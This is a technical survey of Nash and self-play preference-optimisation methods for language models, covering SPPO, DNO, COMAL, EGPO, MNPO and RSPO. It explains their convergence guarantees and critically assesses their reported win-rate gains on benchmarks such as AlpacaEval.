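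The constant η/2 is a rough approximation of log Z. Wu and colleagues justify it by assuming that each comparison is either a certain win or a certain loss, with equal chance. With enough samples, every response then wins about half the time, so there is nothing to learn. When win rates differ, log Z is larger than η/2, because Z is an average of exponentials and the average win rate is 1/2. The target probabilities therefore add up to more than one. If the responses have a strict ranking and the better one always wins, they add up to 1.04 at η = 1 and to about 15 at η = 10. The model can't match all the targets, so the regression can only fit them approximately.

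Munos and colleagues subtract the same 1/2 in their policy gradient, where it doesn't change the expected gradient because the samples always come from the policy being trained. SPPO samples only at the start of each round. The first update of the round is the same as an unpenalised self-play step, but the constant affects later updates because the policy has moved away from π_t.

SPPO doesn't strictly need K² comparisons. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) rewrites the regression as a loss on single pairs, with a target of 1 − log Z for the winner and −log Z for the loser, in units of η. A single verdict is a noisy estimate of a win rate, but the noise only adds a constant to the average squared error, so more comparisons make the estimate more precise without changing the ideal solution. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the targets ignore how similar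 the responses are in meaning, and adjusts the preference margin to account for this similarity.

### DNO in theory and in practice

Direct Nash optimisation (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues, starts from the same unpenalised update and cancels Z by comparing two responses. It differs from INPO in using a cross-entropy loss, which scores predicted probabilities. The model's prediction for a pair is

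σ((1/η) · [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − log(π(y') / π_t(y'))]),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The target is σ(P(y beats π_t) − P(y' beats π_t)). If the two responses win 80% and 40% of the time against the current policy, the target is σ(0.4), or about 60%. When prediction and target agree on every pair, the policy has made exactly the self-play update.

The target depends only on each response's win rate against π_t, so the pairs can come from any source that covers the relevant responses, including a stronger model. Developers can therefore collect a large batch of pairs and fit the model to them by ordinary regression. But they need accurate win rates for both responses in every pair, a requirement that Rosset and colleagues consider unrealistic.

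The algorithm they actually ran is different. For each prompt, the model in training generated five responses, and they added one from GPT-4-Turbo as a teacher. GPT-4-Turbo also judged the candidates side by side, rating them on a six-point scale. Only responses with 5 or 6 points could be winners, and the loser had to be at least two points lower, or one point if the winner came from the model in training. They trained on these pairs with the DPO loss, using π_t as the anchor.

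The ratings replace the win rates. Rosset and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo a best-effort general preference model because it is given the candidates together. But giving each candidate a single number puts them in order, so the training data can no longer contain cycles among them, and cycles were the main theoretical reason for using the game.

With a teacher, the model no longer plays only itself. Even with true win rates, one in five of the comparisons for each of the model's own responses would be against the teacher. In the first round, the teacher's answer won in about half of the new training pairs. By the third round, the model's own answer beat the teacher's in 64% of the new pairs. Training therefore involved a lot of imitation at first and moved closer to self-play as the model improved.

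The DPO loss changes the size of the step. Win rates can differ by at most one, so the theoretical target always lies between 27% and 73%, but the DPO loss sets it to 100%, which no finite change in the policy can reach. Rosset and colleagues reply that multiplying the win rates and 1/η by the same constant leaves the ideal policy unchanged while pushing the target towards 100%, and that keeping only pairs with large margins improves the approximation. Even so, the size of each step depends on when training stops, and they trained for at most one epoch on each new batch.

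Rosset and colleagues conclude that a carefully designed iterative version of DPO could approach a Nash equilibrium. The first gradient step of each round gives this some support. At the start of a round, the policy equals its anchor, so DPO predicts an even chance for every pair. On random pairs from π_t, the average correction is then proportional to P(y beats y') − 1/2, so the first step points in the self-play direction. This agreement with self-play weakens as the policy moves away from its anchor, and the filtered pairs and the teacher's answers weaken it further. Zhang and colleagues describe practical DNO as an online version of DPO.

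The practical algorithm also reuses pairs from earlier rounds. It returns the policy that does best on validation data, while the theoretical algorithm returns the mixture of all its policies.

The main differences between the methods are:

| method | opponent | training signal | data for each prompt | role of the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | current policy | reinforcement learning on win rates | comparisons among several samples | possible starting point |
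| Nash-MD | mixture of current and reference policies | policy gradient | one response from each player, one comparison | part of the opponent, and KL anchor |
| online IPO | current policy | squared error of the margin, target 1/(2τ) | two samples, one verdict | anchor |
| INPO | current policy | squared error of the margin, target η/2 | two samples, one verdict | part of the anchor |
| SPPO | current policy | squared error for each response | K samples, up to K² comparisons | starting point |
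| DNO, theory | current policy | cross-entropy on differences in win rate | two responses and their win rates | none |
| DNO, practice | current policy and a teacher | DPO loss on filtered pairs | five samples, one teacher answer, a rating for each | starting point |

### Other penalties and more opponents

SPO, SPPO and DNO limit how far the policy moves in each round, but not in total. *RSPO* (regularised self-play policy optimisation, 2025) warns that after several rounds of SPPO, the policy can be far from the reference policy, where a small preference model such as PairRM may be less reliable. RSPO adds a term to the self-play loss that penalises moving away from the reference policy, and this penalty needn't be the usual KL divergence.

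Different penalties discourage different changes to the policy. The usual KL divergence averages over the trained policy's responses, so it rises little when the policy drops a response that the reference policy gives often. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often. Moving from 99% A to 100% A raises the usual KL divergence only from 0.64 to 0.69, but raises the forward one from 1.61 to infinity. A forward penalty therefore keeps some probability on every answer the reference policy gives, which could matter in a cycle, where an answer that loses now may win against a later policy. The equilibrium also changes, because the exponential formula for the regularised Nash policy holds only for the usual KL penalty.

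Another extension, multiplayer Nash preference optimisation (MNPO, 2025), trains a policy against a population of policies instead of only its current self. When the objective averages the pairwise win rates, this is equivalent to training against one opponent that picks a random member of the population for each response. This is average-case training against that mixture if the population is fixed, and ordinary self-play if it contains only the current policy. A population that combines the current policy with older or outside models falls between these two cases.

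After the second round of the cycle example, the policy gives A 73.8% of the time. Against this policy alone, C has the highest win rate, 60%, compared with 53% for A. Against the starting policy, A wins 58% and C 42%. If the population consists of these two policies with equal weight, A averages 56% and C 51%, so the next round favours A and training reacts more slowly to the newest policy.

Munos and colleagues tried a version of this idea called Nash-EMA, in which the opponent is a single model whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. This only approximates a mixture of past policies, but it takes less memory and compute than storing and sampling from all of them.

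An average win rate over a population of opponents can still hide a weak matchup. A policy that wins 70% of the time against four opponents and 30% against a fifth averages 62%. Worst-case training would focus on the fifth opponent, while an equally weighted average gives it only 20% of the weight.

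## Does training reach the equilibrium?

Plain self-play can miss the equilibrium completely, even with exact win rates and only three responses. Take the earlier cycle with 70% win rates, start again from the reference policy (A 20%, B 60%, C 20%) and run self-play with η = 5. The Nash policy is an equal mixture, but the policy circles around it:

| rounds | A | B | C | worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
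| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 34% |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 32% |

After three rounds the worst win rate is higher than at the start, so a short run can look successful. Later rounds undo the improvement, and the policy moves in wider and wider circles around the equilibrium.

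To see why, let u be the equal mixture and measure the policy's distance from it by KL(u ‖ π). Taking the logarithm of the update and averaging over u's responses gives

KL(u ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(u ‖ π_t) + log Z − η/2,

because u wins exactly half its comparisons with any policy. As with SPPO, log Z is larger than η/2 whenever the responses' win rates differ. The distance therefore grows in every round unless all three win rates are already equal. In this run it rises from 0.14 to 1.17. A smaller step size only slows the drift.

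Self-play doesn't circle when one response beats every other by some margin and the steps are small enough. It settles on that response, because the response's advantage outweighs the growth in log Z. So circling matters only to the extent that real preferences lack a clear winner.

### The average policy and the last one

The regret guarantee for self-play applies to the average iterate, which is the mixture of all the policies in a run, and not to the last iterate, which is the final policy. In this example, the average of the 17 policies from round 0 to round 16 gives A 27% of the time, B 37% and C 36%, and it wins at least 48% of its comparisons with any opponent. The final policy is guaranteed to win only 32%.

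Using the average of several language models' outputs means storing every saved model. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 18 rounds of training would fill nearly 300 GB. In 2024, Liu and colleagues knew of nobody who had averaged language models' outputs in this way. Averaging the parameters would produce a single model, but its probabilities would not be the average of the original models' probabilities. Developers use the last iterate, so a useful guarantee has to cover it.

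### Resetting the reference policy

A KL penalty stops the circling because its pull towards the reference policy can outweigh the outward drift. Liu and colleagues prove that self-play then approaches the regularised Nash policy if the updates are exact and η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5). Each round multiplies the KL divergence from this policy by at most 1 − ητ/2. With the largest allowed η, halving the divergence takes up to about 70 rounds at τ = 0.1 and about 6,900 at τ = 0.01. A weaker penalty brings the solution closer to the original game's Nash policy but makes the proven rate much slower.

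COMAL, the algorithm from Liu and colleagues, gets around this by moving the anchor. It solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. In plain self-play, each new policy is a reply to the previous one. In COMAL, it is the best reply to itself, which reverses the drift. If π* is any Nash policy of the original game, then

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − (P(π* beats π_{t+1}) − 1/2) / τ.

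Both subtracted terms are at least zero, because a KL divergence is never negative and π* wins at least half the time against any policy. So no reset can increase the distance, whatever the value of τ.

In the 70% cycle with τ = 0.1, the first three solutions are (0.37, 0.45, 0.18), (0.44, 0.32, 0.24) and (0.40, 0.27, 0.32). The policy still circles the equilibrium, but its distance from it falls from 0.14 to 0.07, then 0.03, then 0.01.

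Liu and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to a Nash policy of the original game, even if each regularised game is solved only approximately, as long as every stage makes enough progress. The theorem doesn't give the number of rounds needed. It also assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. This is a strong condition, because any response that a Nash policy can produce must win exactly half its comparisons with that policy. A cycle that includes all the responses satisfies the condition. It fails if one response beats all the others, or if the model could produce a nonsensical answer that loses to everything. The paper's proof of convergence needs this assumption, but the equation above doesn't, so the policy still can't drift away from a Nash policy when the assumption fails.

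Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) is a similar method from around the same time. Liu and colleagues describe both as variants of a classical algorithm called the conceptual prox method. MPO also has a last-iterate guarantee, but its theory requires solving each regularised game exactly.

### What COMAL achieved in experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested COMAL on three responses, where B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. The Nash policy gives A and C 4/11 of the time each and B 3/11. Only COMAL reached this policy. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO cycled away from it, and DPO was the most extreme, jumping between policies that almost always gave a single response. INPO converged, but to the solution of the regularised game, which left a constant duality gap.

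For the language model test, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. An equal mixture of two Bradley-Terry reward models supplied the preferences and also judged the results, on prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. COMAL used INPO to solve each regularised game and reset the reference policy every six rounds, for 18 rounds in total. The results contain a small version of the conflict between the two objectives:

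| model | win rate against the starting model | lowest win rate against another trained model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.4% | 21.4% |
| INPO | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| iterative IPO | 94.2% | 39.8% |
| COMAL | 90.4% | 60.3% |

COMAL would rank last if the models were judged only by their win rate against the starting model, but it has by far the best result against its strongest tested opponent.

The Llama runs don't isolate the effect of the resets. INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated quickly after six rounds, so the table uses their checkpoints from that point. COMAL ran for another 12 rounds with a per-step penalty (1/η) 50 times stronger. Versions of INPO and iterative IPO that used the strong penalty throughout remained stable but improved less. No run in the main comparison strengthened the penalty after six rounds without also resetting the reference policy.

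A second experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B, is a fairer comparison because all the methods used the same 1/η. COMAL beat iterative IPO 56.9% of the time and INPO 57.9% of the time, so the resets seem to help, though less than the Llama results suggest. In the 2024 version of the paper, which used the smaller Qwen2-1.5B and up to 42 rounds, COMAL's best checkpoint beat INPO's best checkpoint by only 51.3% to 48.7%. Its main advantage there was that it kept improving until the sixth pass through the prompts, while INPO began to decline after the fifth.

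These experiments are also far from the conditions of the theory. The Qwen2.5 runs used a step size of η = 500 and ητ = 1/3, so τ was about 0.0007. For that τ, the theorem for the regularised game allows a step size of only about 0.0013. This condition is sufficient, so larger steps may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The 18 rounds also included only two resets before the end of training.

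### Looking one step ahead

Solving a whole game before every reset takes a lot of compute. Extra-gradient methods are designed to give a similar benefit with two ordinary steps, and Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) apply them to preference training in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. The algorithm first takes a trial step against the current policy, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using win rates against the trial policy. The opponent in the real step is therefore a forecast of the next policy, rather than the current policy itself. Both steps include the usual pull towards the reference policy.

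The effect appears in the 70% cycle even without that pull. At η = 5, the trial step leads to (0.29, 0.58, 0.13), the same as ordinary self-play. Against this policy, A does slightly better than before and B does worse, so the real step leads to (0.32, 0.52, 0.15). The distance from the equal mixture falls from 0.14 to 0.12, whereas ordinary self-play would raise it to 0.18.

For the regularised game, Zhou and colleagues prove that the distance between EGPO's last iterate and the solution shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per round. The step size η must be at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1), where K is the number of possible responses. With three responses and τ = 0.1, each round can remove about 1.4% of the distance. With a million responses and the same τ, halving the distance would take up to 14 million rounds, and a language model can produce far more than a million responses.

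The paper also shows how to approximate the original game's Nash policy. To bring the duality gap down to ε, it sets τ to ε/(4 log K) and uses a reference policy that gives each of the K responses probability 1/K. No opponent's KL divergence from that policy can exceed log K, so the penalty stays small. The last iterate reaches the target in roughly 1/(ηε) rounds, but this assumes exact win rates. A uniform reference policy also makes little sense for language, since almost every possible string is gibberish. Liu and colleagues get the same kind of approximation in roughly 1/ε² rounds by setting τ proportional to ε.

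Random errors in the win rates don't change how fast EGPO converges in the regularised game, but they stop it from reaching the equilibrium exactly. The remaining error is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by the penalty strength τ, so noise does more harm when the penalty is weak.

Optimistic methods make the forecast with less computation by assuming that the latest win rates will also apply in the next round. ONPO, a 2025 method from Zhang and colleagues, applies this to the original game. According to Zhou and colleagues' comparison, it needs on the order of 1/ε rounds to reach a duality gap of ε, while ordinary self-play needs on the order of 1/ε². For a gap of 0.01, that is 100 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. But ONPO's guarantee covers only the average of its policies, so the storage problem returns.

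### EGPO's win rates

Zhou and colleagues implement EGPO with a form of the online IPO loss. In theory, the two responses in each pair must be drawn uniformly from all responses. They approximate this by sampling from the current policy at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and by allowing only the ten most likely tokens at each position.

In simulations with a short list of responses, EGPO's advantage was greatest with the weakest penalty, τ = 0.01. With stronger penalties, ordinary self-play on the regularised game did almost as well.

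The language model experiment used one copy of Gemma 2 2B as the policy and another, fine-tuned to compare responses, as both the source of preferences and the judge. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Each method trained for ten epochs, and the authors kept the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference policy:

| method | win rate against the reference policy | EGPO's win rate against it |
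|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD, IPO-style loss | 72.8–72.9% | 53–56% |
| online IPO | 71.8–72.8% | 56–58% |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 51–53% |
| Nash-MD, policy gradient | 55.1–55.2% | 74% |

EGPO's win rate against the reference policy is at most seven percentage points higher than MPO's, and EGPO barely beats MPO head to head. Part of the gap against the reference policy could come from choosing checkpoints by the same measure that the table reports. This selection also favours checkpoints with good average-case performance, although the methods are supposed to solve a worst-case game. EGPO also needs two gradient steps for each policy update, so training the methods for the same number of epochs doesn't give them the same number of updates.

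MPO beats Nash-MD in 51% to 54% of direct comparisons, despite having a lower win rate against the reference policy. Win rates against a common baseline can therefore rank two close competitors in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues call this behaviour non-transitive, but the three policies don't form a cycle, because MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference policy.

### Keeping two anchors

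Most of these proofs treat a policy as a table in which one response's probability can change independently of the others. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study policies whose parameters each affect many responses at once, as a neural network's do. For online IPO, they prove convergence only if the KL penalty is strong enough. They leave open whether weaker penalties cause instability or the proof requires a stronger penalty than necessary.

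The proximal method splits the regularised game into a series of easier games, called proximal subgames. Each subgame keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and adds another for moving away from the previous subgame's solution. The reference policy stays fixed, while the previous solution changes as training progresses. COMAL has only the second penalty, so it aims for the equilibrium of the original game, whereas the proximal method aims for that of the regularised game.

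If the second penalty is ten times as strong as the first, each subgame has an effective penalty of 11τ. The stronger penalty makes each subgame much easier to solve but slows progress from one subgame to the next. At the proven rate, the KL divergence from the solution shrinks by a factor of 1.05 with each subgame, so halving it takes about 14 subgames.

The resulting guarantee covers the last iterate for any τ up to 1. Getting within ε of the solution takes on the order of 1/ε updates for a single prompt and 1/ε² for many prompts. The number of comparisons grows faster, as 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴ respectively. Tiapkin and colleagues verify the conditions the guarantee requires for simple softmax policies and for a class of well-behaved parametrisations, which are still quite different from a transformer.

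Nash Prox, the practical version, uses a moving average of the policy's own past parameters as its second anchor instead of solving the subgames one at a time. Nash-EMA used a similar average as the opponent. On a simulated choice problem with cyclic preferences and a neural network policy, Nash Prox came closer to equilibrium than the other methods, averaged over 25 runs. EGPO's two steps weren't enough to stabilise training, and online DPO diverged.

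Tiapkin and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter judge and evaluated it with a separate 27-billion-parameter one. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the starting model, 56.3% against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO. The last two margins are small, but their 99.9% confidence intervals are about 1.7 points either way, so they are unlikely to be noise in the evaluation. Online DPO also beat online IPO, 52.8% to 47.2%, even though it isn't designed to solve the game and had failed on the simulated problem. Stability on a small cyclic game is evidently a poor guide to how methods rank on real prompts. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that each configuration would take around a thousand GPU-hours.

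The guarantees differ in which game they solve and which policy they cover:

| method | game | policy covered | rounds in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-play, no penalty | original | average | about 1/ε² |
| self-play with KL penalty | regularised | last | error shrinks by a constant factor |
| COMAL | original | last | no limit given for exact convergence |
| MPO | regularised, then original | last | constant factor for the first, no limit for the second |
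| EGPO | regularised | last | constant factor |
| EGPO, small τ and uniform reference | original, approximately | last | about 1/(ηε) |
| ONPO | original | average | about 1/ε |
| Nash Prox (theoretical version) | regularised | last | about 1/ε, or 1/ε² with many prompts |

### Responses that training never samples

Even with an algorithm that can solve the game, training may miss the equilibrium, because self-play learns about a response only by sampling it, and a strong response may be extremely rare at first. Suppose τ = 0.01 and a response has a 25-point win-rate advantage. The regularised Nash policy multiplies its odds under the reference policy by exp(25), or about 72 billion. A response that the reference policy gives once in ten billion attempts could therefore get most of the probability at equilibrium, but training would almost certainly never sample it.

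In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game and prove that the number of samples INPO needs to approach its equilibrium grows exponentially with 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, their bound implies that even after 900 million samples, INPO has at least a 95% chance of having made no substantial progress towards equilibrium.

Their algorithm, ENPO, trains a second policy to explore. In each round it:

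1. collects pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer;
2. fits a new policy to the estimated win rates, with an extra term that keeps it close to the previous policy;
3. chooses the next explorer to produce responses on which the new policy and some plausible alternative disagree, especially where the existing data can't settle the disagreement.

For the regularised game, ENPO's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, without the exponential dependence on 1/τ, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. A variant called BENPO reduces the growth to log T but must solve a full minimax problem in every round. Neither is practical for a language model. ENPO assumes a finite set of candidate policies, and the number of samples it needs in round t grows as t³.

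Nan and colleagues therefore tested a simpler version, DENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained for three rounds of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts and repeated each configuration three times. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a statistical correction for response length, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| step size | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| default | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 2 × default | 52.1% | 52.6% |
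| 4 × default | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 × default | 30.2% | 58.3% |

At the default step size, DENPO is slightly worse than INPO on this measure and on the paper's other three. With large steps, DENPO keeps improving while INPO collapses to below the untrained model's 34.8%. With each method at its best step size, DENPO leads by 4.6 points.

This is good evidence that DENPO tolerates larger steps, but much weaker evidence that exploration is the reason. The term that keeps DENPO close to the previous policy could also explain it, and these runs don't separate the two effects. The training feedback came from a reward model that scores each response, so it contained no cycles, and the experiment couldn't test whether exploration helps when preferences are cyclic.

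### Solving the game without training

The game is much easier to solve if the only possible moves are a few responses that the model has already written. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw N responses to a prompt and use a preference model to compare every pair. Their Best-of-Nash method then finds the exact equilibrium of the resulting game by linear programming and samples the final answer from it.

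A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic self-play over the same N responses. It returns the average of its policies, which is practical here because each policy is just a list of N probabilities.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3εC in the full game, which includes responses it never sampled. Here ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the base model, and C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. The bound requires N to be at least 4C · log(2/ε). If there are ten equally likely responses and ε = 0.02, N must be at least 185 and the gap is at most 0.6, which guarantees a win rate of only 20%. For long answers, C is so large that the bound is vacuous and the required N is impractical.

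The paper proves that every algorithm has a gap of at least εC/(2√2) in some games, because a small average error can hide a large error on one crucial pair. With 100 equally likely responses, the average error can be just 0.004 while one pair is wrong by 28 percentage points, which is enough to change which response should win.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with N = 64, and 100 prompts from each dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the answers with reference answers from the datasets, and ties counted as half a win:

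| dataset | base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summarisation) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On TLDR, both methods matched a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. With only 100 prompts per dataset, the differences between the two methods are too small to interpret. The improvements over the base model are large, but any sensible way of choosing among 64 answers would produce some of that gain, so this table can't show how much the equilibrium contributes. Each prompt also requires 2,016 comparisons, and the method can't return a good answer that isn't among the base model's 64.

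## How large are the reported win-rate gains?

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark that most of these papers share, models trained with methods from 2025 and 2026 have win rates about 7 to 18 percentage points higher than the starting model's, but only one to five points higher than the best rival method's.

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. For each prompt, a judge model compares the tested model's answer with one from an outside model, normally GPT-4 Turbo. A statistical correction then estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Papers usually quote this length-controlled win rate.

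Two papers supply most of the recent figures for text. *RSPO* tests SPPO with an added penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests MNPO, which trains a model against several of its past versions at once. Both papers use about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and three rounds of training. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to image generation with a method called Diff.-NPO.

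### Three kinds of win rate

A paper can compare its trained model with the starting model, with models trained by rival methods, or with an outside model. The table keeps these measurements apart, with the best rival's result on the same measure in brackets:

| method and starting model | judge in training | judge in evaluation | against the starting model | against rival methods | AlpacaEval, against an outside model |
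|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSPO, Mistral-7B | PairRM | PairRM for rivals, GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval | – | 57% against SPPO, 55% against iterative DPO, 50% against SimPO | 17.1% → 35.4% (32.1%) |
| RSPO, Llama-3-8B | PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 43.7% after training (38.8%) |
| MNPO, Gemma-2-9B | ArmoRM | GPT-5-mini | – | – | 50.2% → 57.3% (56.1%) |
| Diff.-NPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | five image scorers | the same five | 73–79% (71–77%) | – | – |
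| Diff.-NPO, SDXL | five image scorers | the same five | 77–78% (72–75%) | – | – |
| SPPO (2024), Mistral-7B | PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 17.1% → 28.5% (26.4%) |
| DNO (2024), a 7B model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 7% → 33% |

Figures from different columns can't be meaningfully ranked because the opponents differ. Nash Prox won 94% of its comparisons with its starting model, a small model before preference training, while RSPO won 35% against GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger commercial system.

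The Bradley-Terry formula can roughly relate the columns by turning each AlpacaEval win rate into a score relative to GPT-4 Turbo. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one would beat the other. By this calculation, RSPO's rise from 17.1% to 35.4% corresponds to beating the starting model 73% of the time. MNPO's rise from 50.2% to 57.3% corresponds to beating its starting model 57% of the time, and its lead over INPO corresponds to beating INPO only 51% of the time.

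The same calculation predicts that RSPO would beat SPPO 58% of the time, iterative DPO 60% and SimPO 54%. With PairRM as the judge, the actual win rates were 57%, 55% and 50%. The different judge and prompts, along with the length correction, may explain part of the discrepancy. The calculation also relies on the assumption that Nash-style methods are designed to avoid, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the gains.

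Figures within the AlpacaEval column aren't directly comparable either. Gemma-2-9B scored 50% before MNPO training, higher than Mistral-7B scored after RSPO training, but Gemma is a larger, newer model and was scored by a different judge. The fairest measure of a method is its lead over other methods that used the same starting model, prompts, feedback and judge.

### What RSPO adds to SPPO

By that standard, RSPO has the clearest gain. SPPO used the same starting model, prompts and preference model, and reached 28.5% in its original paper. When *RSPO* repeated the experiment for up to nine rounds, SPPO's best result was 29.2%, so RSPO's lead is about six points. The best version of iterative DPO, from the company Snorkel AI, scored 26.4%.

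The strongest competing method was SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy. It learns from a fixed dataset instead of through self-play, and it scored 32.1%, about three percentage points below RSPO.

The penalty slows progress at first. After one round, RSPO scored lower than SPPO on all three starting models the paper tested. On Mistral-7B, it scored 23.2% against SPPO's 24.8%, then moved ahead in the second round. Without the penalty, further training eventually lowered the score. The repeated SPPO run peaked in round three and fell to 22.9% by round eight, while its average answer grew from 1,802 characters in round one to 3,402 in round nine. A method's reported gain therefore depends partly on when training stops.

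The gain also depends on the choice of penalty. For Mistral-7B, the best penalty combined the usual KL divergence with the forward KL divergence. Cutting the forward part to a tenth of its weight lowered the win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%, about the same as SimPO. For Llama-3-8B, the usual KL penalty alone worked best, reaching 43.7% against SPPO's 38.8%. The forward penalty alone reached less than 37%, which was worse than using no penalty. On Gemma-2-2B, the best penalty improved on SPPO by only 1.3 points, from 50.5% to 51.8%.

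*RSPO* tunes the penalty separately for each model, so its headline gains reflect a well-chosen penalty. A developer who picked the penalty in advance should expect smaller gains.

### What MNPO adds to INPO

MNPO's advantage is smaller. Wu and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B-it and used the reward model ArmoRM to choose the winning responses. They also ran the older methods themselves:

| model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
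|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.2% | 45.0% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

Arena-Hard also measures win rates, but on harder prompts. In MT-Bench, a judge rates answers out of ten. MNPO leads INPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 4.2 on Arena-Hard. Starting from Llama-3-8B, INPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 24.8% to 41.5%, and MNPO raised it to 42.9%. The older method, INPO, therefore achieved most of MNPO's 18-point gain.

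Wu and colleagues attribute MNPO's gains to the larger number of players. In their tests, MNPO scored 54.3% on AlpacaEval with two players, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. But they count the current policy and the reference policy as separate opponents, which already makes INPO a three-player method, so the number of players can't explain why three-player MNPO beats it. SPPO, which counts as a two-player method, scored 1.6 points higher than two-player MNPO.

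Tuning could account for some of the difference. The MNPO runs followed a search over five values of a scaling parameter and six possible weights for each of two past policies. The INPO runs used the settings from the original INPO paper.

A second version of MNPO trains three policies together, each with its own reward model. Their AlpacaEval win rates were 57.6%, 56.0% and 59.6%. The 59.6% is the highest of any method in the paper, but the 56.0% is slightly below INPO's win rate. The policy that did best on AlpacaEval did worst of the three on MT-Bench, so it isn't obvious which one a developer should keep. This version uses two extra reward models, so its gains don't come from the same feedback as the baselines'. It also has no equilibrium guarantee, because players with different preferences are no longer in a constant-sum game.

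### The judge can matter as much as the training

Wu and colleagues also had three different judges score four of their models. The table gives the average AlpacaEval win rate and standard deviation over three runs:

| model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 47.8 ± 0.9% | 42.0 ± 0.1% | 50.0 ± 0.2% |
| DPO | 48.3 ± 1.3% | 43.9 ± 0.5% | 54.0 ± 0.3% |
| INPO | 49.3 ± 1.0% | 47.8 ± 0.1% | 56.2 ± 0.1% |
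| MNPO | 54.1 ± 1.6% | 49.2 ± 0.1% | 57.2 ± 0.1% |

Changing the judge moves the starting model's score by eight points, slightly more than MNPO training raises it under any one judge. The four models rank in the same order under every judge, but the gaps between them vary. INPO improves on the starting model by 1.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and by 6.2 with GPT-5-mini. MNPO's lead over INPO is 4.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini.

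How the MNPO model compares with other models also depends on the benchmark. It trails Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by five points on AlpacaEval, where Claude scores 62.2%, but by 25 points on Arena-Hard with the same judge. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger open model, scores far below MNPO on AlpacaEval, at 29.4%, but well above it on Arena-Hard, at 59.2%. A good AlpacaEval score therefore doesn't show that a 9-billion-parameter model has caught up with larger ones in general.

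### How much could be chance?

A standard deviation of 0.1 points describes only how much the score varies between runs on the same 805 prompts. The score would also change with a different set of prompts. If we treat each prompt as an independent win or loss, a model with a true win rate of 50% would score between 46.5% and 53.5% on 95% of sets of this size. When two models answer the same prompts, some of this variation affects both, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score. Even so, a one-point lead on one benchmark is weak evidence that one method is better.

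Training a model again with the same method also changes its score. *RSPO*'s run of SPPO scored 1.6 points higher than the original after one round, 1.5 higher after two and 0.6 higher after three. These differences are about as large as MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval. *RSPO* reports no error bars for its own results, but the method's lead over SPPO on Mistral-7B is about four times the largest difference.

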